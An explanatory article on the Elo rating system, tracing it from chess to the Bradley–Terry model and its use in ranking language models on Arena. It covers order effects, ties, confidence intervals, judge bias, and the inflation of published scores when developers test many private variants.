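# Elo Ratings for Language Models: Pairwise Comparison, Judge Bias and Non-Transitive Results

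## How Elo ratings work in chess

The Elo rating system gives each competitor in a two-sided contest a number, called an Elo rating, and the difference between two competitors' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. The physicist Arpad Elo devised it for chess around 1960, and other sports and games have since adopted it. Researchers now also use it to rate language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. They start from pairwise comparisons, each of which is a verdict on which of two answers to the same prompt (the text a user gives the model, such as a question or an instruction) is better, or that they tie. These verdicts are similar enough to chess results that the same arithmetic works on both. Whether the resulting ratings are as reliable as chess ratings depends on the assumptions behind the arithmetic, which are easiest to see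 in chess.

### The problem and the system before Elo's

Nobody can observe a chess player's skill directly, so a rating has to be based on game results (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss). Scoring seven points in ten games against masters is a better performance than scoring seven in ten against beginners, so the rating has to account for the strength of the opponents as well as the score. The opponents' strength must also be inferred from game results.

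From 1950 the US Chess Federation used a rating system designed by Kenneth Harkness, its business manager. The main formula took the average rating of a player's opponents, added 50 points for every win and subtracted 50 for every loss. The player's rating was the average of four such figures. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) pointed out that this formula could lower a player's rating after a perfect score and raise it after a loss in every game. For example, a player rated 2300 who beats five opponents averaging 1900 is credited with a performance of 1900 + 250 = 2150, while a player rated 1500 who loses to all five is credited with 1900 − 250 = 1650.

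Elo (1903–1992) came to the United States from Hungary as a boy, taught physics at Marquette University in Milwaukee and won the Wisconsin state championship eight times. In 1959 the federation's president set up a committee to review its ratings, with Elo as chairman. Elo argued that rating players is a measurement problem, and that no system then in use drew on the theory of measurement, which was well over a century old. The federation adopted his replacement in 1960. FIDE, the world chess federation, followed in 1970, and Elo did its calculations himself for years. György Karoly and Roger Cook independently developed a system on the same principles for the New South Wales chess association at almost the same time as Elo developed his. Elo's 1978 book sets out the whole theory.

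### From performance to expected score

Elo assumed that a player performs at some level in each game, which nobody can measure, and that over many games these levels follow a normal distribution. The average is the player's strength, and it changes only slowly. Elo gave every player the same standard deviation of 200 points, so about two-thirds of a player's performances lie within 200 points of that player's average. He knew that real players differ in steadiness, but calculated that this matters little. If two players have equal standard deviations, the standard deviation of the difference between their performances is 1.41 times the average of the two. If one player's is double the other's, that figure rises only to 1.49.

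The player who performs better on the day wins, so the stronger player's chance of winning is the probability that their performance minus their opponent's is above zero. Because both performances are normally distributed, this difference is too, with a mean equal to the rating gap and a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283 points. With a gap of 160 points, zero lies 160/283 = 0.566 standard deviations below the mean, so the stronger player's chance of winning is 0.714.

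This figure is an expected score, which is the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw. The system does not distinguish between three wins and one loss in every four games and two wins and two draws, because both correspond to an expected score of 0.75.

The modern version keeps the reasoning and swaps the curve. In place of the normal distribution it uses the logistic one, which has a short formula:

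E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here E_A is player A's expected score, R_A is A's rating and R_B is player B's rating. Player B's expected score is 1 − E_A. The formula is a case of the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. The 400 comes partly from the 200-point rating classes that American players already used. According to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), dividing by twice the class width gives a player rated one class higher an expected score of almost exactly 76%, close to three-quarters.

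| Rating gap | Expected score, logistic | Ratio of expected scores | Expected score, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.638 |
| 200 | 0.760 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.760 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 10 to 1 | 0.921 |

Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten, according to ChessBase India's *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating*, so a gap of 800 points means a ratio of 100 to 1.

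### Why the logistic curve won

The normal and logistic curves are practically the same up to a rating gap of about 200 points, but they differ at larger gaps. At 600 points, the weaker player's expected score is 0.017 on the normal curve and 0.031 on the logistic curve, nearly twice as much. The usual explanation for the change to the logistic curve, given for example by the mathematics magazine Plus, is that weaker players win more often than Elo's original model predicted.

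Elo thought the evidence of his day could not show whether the normal or the logistic curve was more accurate. He calculated that in a 100-game match between players rated 400 points apart, the two curves would predict total scores differing by 1.2 points, while chance alone would move the total by about 2.7. Even over 1,000 games, the difference (11.6 points) would not be much larger than the noise (8.6). His own check of 4,795 tournament pairings from the early 1960s found no significant departure from the normal curve. In the meantime, convenience favoured the logistic curve, because a computer can evaluate its one-line formula without storing a table. In the 1986 edition of his book, Elo wrote that both federations had programmed the logistic formula, and that it might describe reality better for large rating gaps.

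Later and larger collections of games show that neither curve is quite right. In the data behind ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*, favourites scored 88.2% over the 836 games with a rating gap of exactly 400 points. The logistic curve predicts 90.9% and the normal curve 92.1%. Sampling error on that many games is at most about one percentage point, so the shortfall is probably real. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, likewise reports that results from 53,305 tournaments played between 2010 and 2014 did not follow the table in FIDE's handbook. That table is still based on Elo's normal curve, and FIDE (2023) reprinted it in the regulations that took effect in March 2024, with an expected score of 0.92 for a 400-point gap.

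Some of the shortfall would appear even if the logistic curve were perfect, because ratings are uncertain. A player rated 1900 has an expected score of 76% against one rated 1700. If the lower-rated player's true rating is equally likely to be 1600 or 1800, the favourite's true expected score is the average of 84.9% and 64.0%, which is 74.5%. The errors present in any rating list therefore pull favourites' results toward 50%.

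### How a result changes a rating

After a game, or after a whole event, the second formula moves the rating toward what the results suggest:

R′ = R + K(S − E)

R is the player's old rating, R′ is the new rating, S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K, the K-factor, is the most points a rating can change after one result. Players gain points when they score higher than expected and lose points when they score lower, in proportion to the difference between S and E.

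A player rated 1613 enters a five-round tournament, with K set at 32:

| Opponent's rating | Expected score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1609 | 0.51 | 0 (loss) |
| 1477 | 0.69 | ½ (draw) |
| 1388 | 0.79 | 1 (win) |
| 1586 | 0.54 | 1 (win) |
| 1720 | 0.35 | 0 (loss) |
| Total | 2.88 | 2.5 |

The new rating is 1613 + 32 × (2.5 − 2.88) = 1601, to the nearest point. The rating fell because the opponents were weaker on average than the player, who was therefore expected to score 2.88 but scored only 2.5, from two wins, two losses and a draw. If the first game had been a draw, the score would have been 3 and the new rating 1617.

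K determines how quickly older results lose influence on a rating. In Elo's derivation, K equals 800 divided by the number of games the old rating represents. The American federation's K of 32 therefore corresponds to 25 games, and the K of 10 that Elo recommended for international masters corresponds to 80. A larger K makes ratings respond faster to real improvement, but also to luck. FIDE's current rules balance these effects by varying K with career stage. K is 40 for a player's first 30 games and for most juniors, 20 for everyone else until they reach 2400, and 10 from then on, even if their rating later falls.

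When two players have the same K, one gains exactly what the other loses. An upset moves many points and an expected win few, so a strong player should gain little from beating weak ones. FIDE's rules for a time weakened this safeguard by treating any rating gap above 400 points as 400. A top player with a K of 10 then gained 10 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.8 points for beating even the weakest opponent. From October 2025, the full gap counts for players rated above 2650, as Chess.com reported in *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025). At a gap of 700, the table gives an expected score of 0.99, so the same win earns 0.1 points. A rating can therefore depend on a player's choice of opponents as well as on how well they play, wherever the assumed curve of expected scores differs from the true one.

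A rating is also less precise than its four digits suggest. Elo calculated that the standard deviation of a player's measured performance is 73 points over 15 games and still 28 points over 100. He compared rating players to measuring the position of a bobbing cork with a stick that is waving in the wind. His formulas nevertheless keep only one number per player and don't record how uncertain it is. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, called this the system's fundamental weakness, because the update treats a newcomer's rating and a veteran's as equally precise. The Glicko systems address this problem, and Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, lists other alternatives that seem better than Elo's system, though FIDE has kept it.

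### Ratings belong to a pool

Both formulas use only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes no predictions. Doubling every rating also changes no predictions if the 400 in the formula becomes 800 and K is doubled. The zero point and the size of a point are therefore conventions, as Elo acknowledged. He kept the existing traditions of the 200-point class and the 2000 reference level for strong club players because players liked them.

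The Elo scale is partly a convention, as FIDE's 2024 adjustment shows. According to FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024), every player rated between 1000 and 2000 received a one-time increase of four-tenths of the distance to 2000, so a player rated 1500 moved to 1700 without playing any better. Adding the same number of points to every rating would have left all predictions unchanged, but this increase changed them by shrinking the gap between 1500 and 2000 from 500 points to 300. FIDE made the change because low-rated players had been scoring better than their ratings predicted.

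A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it. In April 2018, Tatev Abrahamyan had a FIDE rating of 2366 and an American federation rating of 2473. The ratings differed because the two systems had different rules and covered different sets of opponents. Chess programs hold ratings above 3500 on lists based on games between programs, so those ratings are not directly comparable to human FIDE ratings. No formula can compare two groups that never play each other. Elo's method needs enough games across the whole pool to connect its players. If a club's members play only one another, their ratings may be accurate relative to each other but far too high or too low relative to everyone else's.

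### What chess supplies

The rules of chess determine the result of a game, so any two arbiters will record the same one. Elo considered, in passing, having a panel of experts grade each move, as judges grade gymnastics, but chess did not need one. White's advantage of moving first is a known distortion unrelated to the players' skill, but it is worth only about 50 points by Elo's estimate and largely evens out when players alternate colours. No such rules determine which of two written answers is better, so a person or program has to choose, and a rating built on those choices measures success with that judge on those prompts.

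The update formula also assumes that players' strength changes slowly, which is true of most chess players. Young players, however, often improve faster than their ratings. Elo estimated that someone facing an opponent who is 50 points stronger than their listed rating unfairly loses up to 0.07 × K points per game. In 1995 the American federation acknowledged that this was happening on a large scale with school players, and some established members gave up chess because of it. Language models fit the assumption badly in a different way. A fixed version of a model does not improve, so discounting its older results discards good evidence. When the developer releases a new version under the same name, the model's strength can jump overnight, and the older results no longer apply to the current version.

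## The probability model behind the rating

The logistic formula for expected scores is older than Elo's system. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Newman (2022) recounts in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor i one positive number, its strength π_i, and sets the probability that i beats j at

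P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A competitor of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 three times in four. Only the ratio between strengths matters, so multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change any prediction. Newman fixes the scale by setting the geometric mean of the strengths to 1. A competitor's strength is then its odds of beating an average opponent.

Elo points are the same strengths on a logarithmic scale. If s_i is the natural logarithm of π_i, then the log-odds that i beats j are s_i − s_j, and the Elo rating is

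R_i = (400 / ln 10) × s_i + c

The factor 400/ln 10 is about 173.7, and c is any convenient constant, such as 1000. A strength ratio of 3 to 1 is a difference of ln 3 = 1.099 in log-strength, or 191 Elo points. A leaderboard of language models can therefore publish "Elo ratings" without using Elo's update formula.

### Fitting all the verdicts at once

The usual way to estimate the strengths is maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a set of strengths is the probability that they assign to the verdicts that actually occurred. If w_ij is the number of times i beat j, its logarithm is

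log-likelihood = Σ w_ij × ln( π_i / (π_i + π_j) )

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. The fit consists of the strengths that make this sum as large as possible. Setting its slope to zero gives a simple condition: every competitor's expected number of wins, added up over all its comparisons, must equal its actual number.

Suppose three language models are compared 100 times per pair, and A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times and A beats C 60 times. The fitted ratings are 47 points above average for A, average for B and 47 below average for C. These ratings imply that A beats B 56.7% of the time and C 63.3% of the time. Neither figure matches the observed 60%, but together they give A its total of 120 wins. No set of ratings can match all three results, because on a single scale A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C.

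No formula gives the strengths directly, so a computer approaches them in repeated passes. In each pass, Zermelo's method divides each competitor's wins by the sum, over all its comparisons, of 1/(π_i + π_j), and uses the result as the new π_i. Newman rearranged the equation, which cut the number of passes from about 1,270 to 12 on simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, showed that this faster version can fail to converge if it updates all the strengths at once instead of one after another. When the likelihood has a maximum, it has only one, so methods that converge to it differ only in computing time. The maximum does not depend on the order in which the verdicts arrived.

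### Elo's update as one step of the fit

Elo's update follows from the same likelihood, applied to one verdict at a time. For a comparison between A and B with score S and expected score E, the log-likelihood is S ln E + (1 − S) ln(1 − E). Raising A's log-strength slightly raises E at the rate E(1 − E), so the slope of the log-likelihood is

S(1 − E) − (1 − S)E = S − E

Gradient descent, a standard way of fitting statistical models, reduces an error by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that lowers it fastest. Here the error is the logistic loss, the negative log-likelihood. A step of size η changes A's log-strength by η(S − E). Multiplying by 173.7 to convert to Elo points gives R′ = R + K(S − E), with K = 173.7η. A K-factor of 32 corresponds to a step size of about 0.18.

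Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019) set out this derivation in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) had already identified K as a learning rate and noted that fitting all the results at once could replace the update. The Elo update matches a gradient step exactly only for the logistic curve. According to *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021), a true gradient step on Elo's original normal curve contains an extra factor that depends on the rating gap. That factor is about 27% larger at a gap of 400 points than at a gap of zero.

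Elo's system is therefore a running approximation to a Bradley–Terry fit. Because its step size never shrinks, its ratings keep fluctuating. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, proved that they fluctuate around values slightly off the true strengths, although an average of the ratings over time comes close to them. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) shows that, as long as the ratings stay bounded, the predicted win rates of every model that appears often enough are right on average over time. On votes about language models, the largest step size reached this average accuracy fastest but also had the highest loss, so predictions can be right on average while the ratings at any given moment are poor.

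### Why the order of results matters

Two language models start at 1000 with K = 32, and each wins once:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1000 | 1000 |
| After A wins | 1016 | 984 |
| After B wins | 998.5 | 1001.5 |

B gains 17.5 points from its win, more than the 16 A gained, because B had the lower rating when it won. B therefore ends 3 points ahead, while a Bradley–Terry fit to the same two verdicts gives equal ratings. Longer runs widen the gap. If A wins ten comparisons and B then wins the next ten, B finishes 130 points ahead, which implies that B should beat A 68% of the time.

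When two equally strong competitors play with K at 32, each new game removes on average about 9% of any rating gap left by earlier results, so about half the gap is gone after seven games. This emphasis on recent results can make sense for a chess player, since ten wins after ten losses may mean that the player has improved. But a fixed version of a language model cannot improve, and the order of its games is often arbitrary, depending on which prompts someone ran first.

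When many research groups were ranking language models with sequential Elo updates, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how the order of verdicts affects the ratings in *Elo Uncovered*. They simulated 1,000 verdicts between two models with a weighted coin and replayed them in different orders. The ratings were stable when the better model won 60% of the time. Near 50%, a single order could put the wrong model ahead, especially with a large K. Averaging the ratings over 100 shuffled orders steadied them, and further shuffles added little. Human verdicts on answers to 400 prompts followed the same pattern. Ratings barely depended on the settings for two models with a 64–36 split, but were volatile for two models at 51–49 until the team averaged over shuffles. They recommended using at least 100 shuffles, and a smaller K for closely matched models.

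Shuffling removes the effect of order, but it cannot correct an unlucky sample. A model with a true win rate of 51% will lose the majority of 1,000 comparisons about one time in four, and every shuffle of those verdicts contains the same losses. K must also still be chosen. In one simulation, A beat B 51% of the time and B beat C 75% of the time. With K = 1, the average over 100 shuffles wrongly put B 20 points above A, while K = 16 gave the correct order. The ratings with K = 1 had probably not finished moving away from their common starting value, because B led C by only 142 points, when a 75% win rate corresponds to 191.

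A maximum-likelihood fit needs neither K nor shuffles. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed replacing the sequential update with such a fit, called m-ELO, which is essentially the Bradley–Terry model. Arena, the public site that rates language models from its users' blind votes, had already made the same change.

### Four rating methods compared

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024; published at ACL 2025) tested Elo and Bradley–Terry against two alternatives, Glicko and a Markov-chain method. Glicko extends Elo by storing an uncertainty with each rating, so that a model's rating changes faster when it has few results. In the Markov-chain method, imaginary walkers move from model to model, usually toward the winner of a randomly chosen comparison, and the method ranks the models by how often the walkers visit them.

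One dataset held 244,978 comparisons from Arena among 57 models, with between 954 and 30,416 per model. The other, SLAM, held 2,858 comparisons among 11 models, with about 500 per model. The team found triples in which model A won most of its comparisons with model B, and B won most of its comparisons with model C, then counted how often the final ranking placed A, B and C in that order. They also fitted each method on three-quarters of the data and compared its predicted wins with the actual wins in the rest, using the F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match.

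| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo even though it predicted the Arena results best. Its accuracy was the most sensitive to settings, and the best K was below the usual 32. Two runs on SLAM, each averaging 10,000 shuffles, still ranked a pair of models in opposite orders. This contradicts the earlier advice that 100 shuffles are enough, at least for closely matched models. Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large datasets with uneven numbers of comparisons, and Bradley–Terry in other cases.

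The case against sequential Elo is stronger than the case for Glicko, which kept the order of barely more than half the triples on Arena. The differences on SLAM are also small. Its 11 models form only 165 triples, and Bradley–Terry's lead over Elo is at most seven triples. Bradley–Terry's low F1 score on Arena is puzzling. The team found that Bradley–Terry overrated strong models such as GPT-4 Turbo, and they attribute this to the imbalance between that model's 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. Yet a maximum-likelihood fit reproduces each model's total wins on its own training data. The paper's likelihood has no term for ties, so ties may explain part of the discrepancy.

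### Ties

The simplest treatment counts a tie as half a win for each side, as chess does. Szczecinski and Djebbi showed that if A's expected score is E, this treatment implies that A wins with probability E², loses with probability (1 − E)² and ties with probability 2E(1 − E). Under this model, two equal competitors would therefore tie half the time, regardless of the game or the judge.

The Davidson model, from 1970, lets the data determine how common ties are. It adds a parameter ν, which is zero or more:

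P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j))

P(tie) = ν√(π_i π_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j))

Equal competitors now tie with probability ν/(2 + ν). If they tie 30% of the time, ν is 0.86. Setting ν to 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model, and setting it to 2 gives the probabilities implied by half-wins. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) say that a model with explicit ties is more natural for language models than counting ties as half-wins.

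Counting ties as half-wins can give a very different result from the Davidson model. If A beats B 50 times, loses 20 times and ties 30 times, half-wins put A 108 points ahead. With 5 wins, 2 losses and 93 ties, the lead shrinks to 10 points. The Davidson model, fitted to this pair alone, gives a strength ratio of 2.5 to 1 in both cases and changes only the tie parameter ν. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) objects that a long run of draws between two players is relevant to how far apart they are.

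Both treatments assume that a tie indicates similar strength, but *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found no substantial connection between how close two language models' ratings are and how likely they are to tie. Ties were 35–37% more likely on prompts with the lowest scores for difficulty or subjectivity, presumably because both models answer an easy factual question correctly. Skipping the rating update after a tie improved predictions by 1–3% across four rating systems and three datasets, even though the test results still included ties. The gain is small, but it suggests that many ties provide information about the prompt and little about the models.

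### Uncertainty, and models that never lose

For two evenly matched models, the 95% interval around the fitted gap is about ±68 points after 100 comparisons, ±22 after 1,000 and ±7 after 10,000. A true win rate of 51% corresponds to a gap of 7 points, so detecting it takes roughly 10,000 direct comparisons.

With many models, the usual way to estimate uncertainty in the ratings is the bootstrap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as drawing a new log of verdicts at random from the original, with replacement, recomputing all the ratings, repeating this 1,000 times, and reporting the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each model's rating. The resulting interval estimates how far a rating would move with a different sample of verdicts from the same source, but it does not test whether the probability model behind the ratings is right. Daynauth and colleagues make a similar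 point about Arena's intervals, which ran from about 2.2 points below the rating to 2.3 above. They note that a narrow interval does not guarantee how a model will perform against models it has not been compared with.

A model that wins every comparison has no finite fitted rating. If it has won ten out of ten against one opponent, a lead of 400 points gives that record a probability of 39%, 800 points gives 91%, and 1,200 points gives 99%. A larger lead always fits better, so the likelihood has no maximum. The same is true for a group of models that never loses to any model outside it. Han and colleagues state that fitted ratings are finite exactly when, for every division of the competitors into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Bootstrap samples can violate this condition even when the full log satisfies it. If a model has lost once in 20 comparisons, more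 than a third of the samples will omit that loss.

Sequential Elo hides the problem because each win adds only a limited number of points. After ten straight wins with K at 32, the winner leads by 221 points, but that lead reflects K and the starting ratings as much as the evidence. Newman addresses the problem by adding two fictitious games for each competitor against an average opponent, one won and one lost. A model that wins all ten of its real games against an average opponent then has 11 to 1 odds of beating that opponent and a rating 417 points above average. This rating also depends partly on an assumption, but the assumption is explicit and matters less as real verdicts accumulate.

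### What the model takes for granted

All these calculations assume that strength stays fixed while the verdicts accumulate. A new version released under an old name shows up in the data as a sudden change in win rate against unchanged opponents. If the old version won half its comparisons with some opponent, the new version wins 70%, and the log contains equal numbers of each, the fit will put the model 70 points ahead of that opponent. In fact, the old version was level and the new one leads by 147. Treating the two versions as separate competitors avoids this error, but requires knowing the date of the change.

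Elo also assumes that a model's strength is a single quantity. A model that beats another on 80% of coding prompts and 30% of poetry prompts has a lead of 35 points if the two kinds are equally common, and 191 points if nine prompts in ten are about coding. Neither figure describes its performance well on either task. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found that adding terms for how the performances of different models vary together changed the rankings more than any choice about ties did. This is some evidence that one number per model leaves out something important. In the extreme case, the verdicts form a cycle that no single set of ratings can reproduce, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

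The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the verdicts together, which is valid only if the verdicts are independent once the strengths are known. Newman gives an example of a violation from a study of school friendships, in which a student "wins" when another student names them as a friend. If a mutual friendship is counted as two wins, each student always gets one, so the two results are not independent. In data on language models, the more likely causes of dependence are a few users who cast many votes, or many verdicts on the same answers. If 1,000 verdicts consist of 100 pairs of answers, each judged ten times with the same result, they contain only as much information as 100 independent verdicts. The correct interval is then ±68 points, while the standard formula gives ±22. Resampling whole prompts or whole users, instead of single verdicts, gives a more realistic interval.

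The logistic curve is a further assumption, and it can be tested. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, A should beat C 91% of the time. Careless judging alone can break this relationship. If the judge picks at random in one comparison out of five, a true lead of 400 points looks like 272, and a true lead of 800 looks like only 367. Leads are then no longer additive, and a strong model's fitted rating depends on whether it was compared mostly with weak models or close rivals.

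The basic model also has no term for the order in which the judge sees the two answers, so it assumes that order has no effect. That assumption is false if testers assign the positions at random and the first answer still wins clearly more than half the time.

Finally, the model treats all judges as interchangeable. Liu and colleagues drop this assumption in am-ELO, which gives each judge a number for how steeply their verdicts depend on the rating gap. A judge who picks at random has a value near zero, and one who tends to prefer the weaker model has a negative one. In simulations with unreliable judges, the method cut the inconsistency of the ratings to 30% of its level under ordinary Elo. But reversing all the ratings and the sign of every judge's number fits the verdicts equally well, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that most judges vote responsibly.

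## Rating language models from people's votes

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, rated its own assistants with Elo scores before any public leaderboard existed. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared ways of training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and found that teaching a model to rank answers worked much better than teaching it to imitate good ones. In a 2022 follow-up, the company asked crowdworkers which of two answers they preferred and converted their choices into Elo scores, which put different versions of the assistant on one scale.

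Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) mentioned Anthropic's use of Elo when they announced *Chatbot Arena*, the site now called Arena, on 3 May 2023. They belonged to LMSYS, a research group that had just released a language model called Vicuna. No program could then reliably grade answers to open-ended questions. They wanted a system that could rank many models without testing every pair, place a new model after a few trials, and produce a single order. Elo always produces a single order because it rates every model on one numerical scale, even if the voters' preferences have no consistent order.

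The first table ranked nine models using 4,700 votes cast between 24 April and 1 May 2023. Vicuna-13B led with 1169 and StableLM came last with 858, a gap that gives Vicuna an expected score of 86% against StableLM. In the text table that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, all nine models are in the lowest 35 of 427 places, in the same order except that Alpaca and OpenAssistant have swapped. The order has probably lasted partly because these models left the site long ago, so few new votes could have changed it.

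### From sequential Elo to one fit

Arena used sequential Elo updates for its first seven months. The ratings varied considerably with the order of the votes, so the team averaged them over 1,000 shuffled orders, a remedy Boubdir and colleagues also recommended. The averages were stable, but the confidence intervals, which the team took from the same shuffles, were too wide.

On 7 December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes, LMSYS switched to a Bradley–Terry fit. Its *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023) gives two reasons: Arena has the complete vote history, so it does not need to update ratings game by game, and most language models, unlike chess players, do not change. The new ratings were very close to the old averages and the ranking hardly moved, so the main gain was in the confidence intervals, which were now wider for new models with few votes.

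The team also stopped pooling votes for different versions of a model, to satisfy the assumption of constant strength. Until then, votes for the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 had counted toward a single rating. Rated separately, the March version had 1201 points and the June version 1152, which gives the March version an expected score of 57% against the June version. LMSYS could not tell at first whether users really preferred the March version, because the mix of users and prompts might have changed over the summer and the March version had never been compared with models added after it was taken offline. The team put it back online, and it was still performing well after 1,000 new votes. Three years later it still ranks higher, in 307th place to the June version's 318th.

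### What happens to a vote

A user types a prompt, and Arena sends it to two randomly chosen models, favoring the best-rated ones because users like good answers. The two answers appear side by side without names. The user can continue the conversation with both models or vote for one, and Arena reveals the names only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast after the names appear do not affect the rankings, and that the site draws two new models after every vote.

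Arena discards votes in which an answer revealed which model wrote it. Since September 2025 it has also removed votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal, such as people who seem to vote without regard to quality. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The fit also includes terms for answer style, such as length and formatting.

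In May 2026, Arena added votes from another source to its ratings. It had been interrupting 10% of single-model chats and turning them into anonymous comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, users in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the one they had been chatting with. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias to keep it from affecting the ratings.

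A single vote has very little effect on such a fit. A win raises a model's rating by roughly 173.7 × (S − E) divided by the sum of E(1 − E) over all of the model's comparisons, where S is the score and E is the expected score. For a model with 10,000 comparisons against equal opponents, a win adds 173.7 × 0.5 / 2,500, or about 0.03 points. The same win would add 16 points in a sequential update with K = 32.

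The same sum determines the confidence interval. A model with n comparisons against equal opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points, so its 95% interval is about ±12 points after 3,000 votes. Arena used to estimate its intervals with the bootstrap. It later released ranking software (under its former name, LMArena) that calculates them from a formula, which is one reason the software runs more than 30 times faster than the old code.

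### Reading the current table

The table of 22 November 2026 rests on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1527, followed by two other Gemini 4 models at 1520 and 1512. The gaps are easier to interpret as expected scores for the leader:

| Opponent | Rating | Gap | Leader's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1520 | 7 | 51% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) | 1493 | 34 | 55% |
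| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1481 | 46 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1436 | 91 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1305 | 222 | 78% |

Over 100 prompts, the leader would be expected to score 51 against the runner-up. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which Arena lists at a tenth of the leader's price, should score 43 out of 100 against the leader. The top 15 models are within 34 rating points of each other, so a reader choosing a model could reasonably give more weight to price or to a narrower category. The same model also led on software prompts, by one rating point.

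Some rows show the same model at different settings. Claude Opus 4.6 is seventh with its reasoning setting on high and thirteenth without it, 7 points lower. The table ranks models on "everyday chat" rather than general ability. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, joined the table in September but is not in the top 15. Voters can also prefer a wrong answer. In July 2026 Arena added a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes.

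Arena shows a "rank spread" next to each model's rank, running from its best possible rank to its worst. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of the model's own. Suppose the first three models, at 1527, 1520 and 1512, each had an interval of ±5. The leader's interval would run from 1522 to 1532 and overlap only the second model's, so its spread would be 1–2. The third model's interval would end at 1517, so only the leader's would lie entirely above it, and its best possible rank would be 2.

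Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. In this example, the first and third models would be tied because both could be second, even though their intervals do not overlap. The rule therefore produces more ties than comparing the intervals directly.

### Why agents have a different measure

Since June 2026 Arena has also ranked agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent consists of a main model and the software around it, including its tools and any helper models. Arena assigns these parts at random and records how each session goes, rather than using pairwise votes, because a vote on the final product cannot show which part was responsible for its quality.

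A model's score, called its "net improvement", is the average outcome in sessions that used it minus the average across a baseline in which every model is equally likely. If users marked 60% of tasks as successes with one model and the baseline was 55%, its net improvement on that signal would be 5 percentage points. The original table averaged five signals, including explicit approval, praise or complaints in the user's messages, and calls to nonexistent tools. Recent sessions count for more than old ones.

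Each session has its own outcome, so the method needs no opponent and no assumption about how win rates depend on rating gaps. The drawback is that somebody has to define success, whereas a user choosing between two chat answers can weigh whatever seems to matter. Arena's measure of how well agents respond to correction originally covered only what happened after a user objected, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Its measure of recovery from command-line errors had the same flaw. Arena redefined both in the autumn of 2026, which changed many models' results on the command-line measure.

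### Publishing the best of many scores

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed criticism of Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in April 2025. They analysed 2 million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers. Their main complaint was that a few large companies could test many unreleased versions of a model under codenames and then publish only the best result. In comparisons collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 such versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, as well as 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

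Suppose a developer submits N identical copies of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each copy's score is the true rating plus an error, because each copy receives a finite number of votes. The highest of the N scores is likely to have a positive error, so on average it exceeds the true rating. It is still presented as an ordinary estimate, with an interval that doesn't account for the selection.

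For normally distributed errors, the expected excess is the standard error multiplied by 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Combined with the standard error of 347/√n, this gives the following inflation in rating points:

| Copies tested | 500 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 24 | 10 |
| 27 | 31 | 13 |
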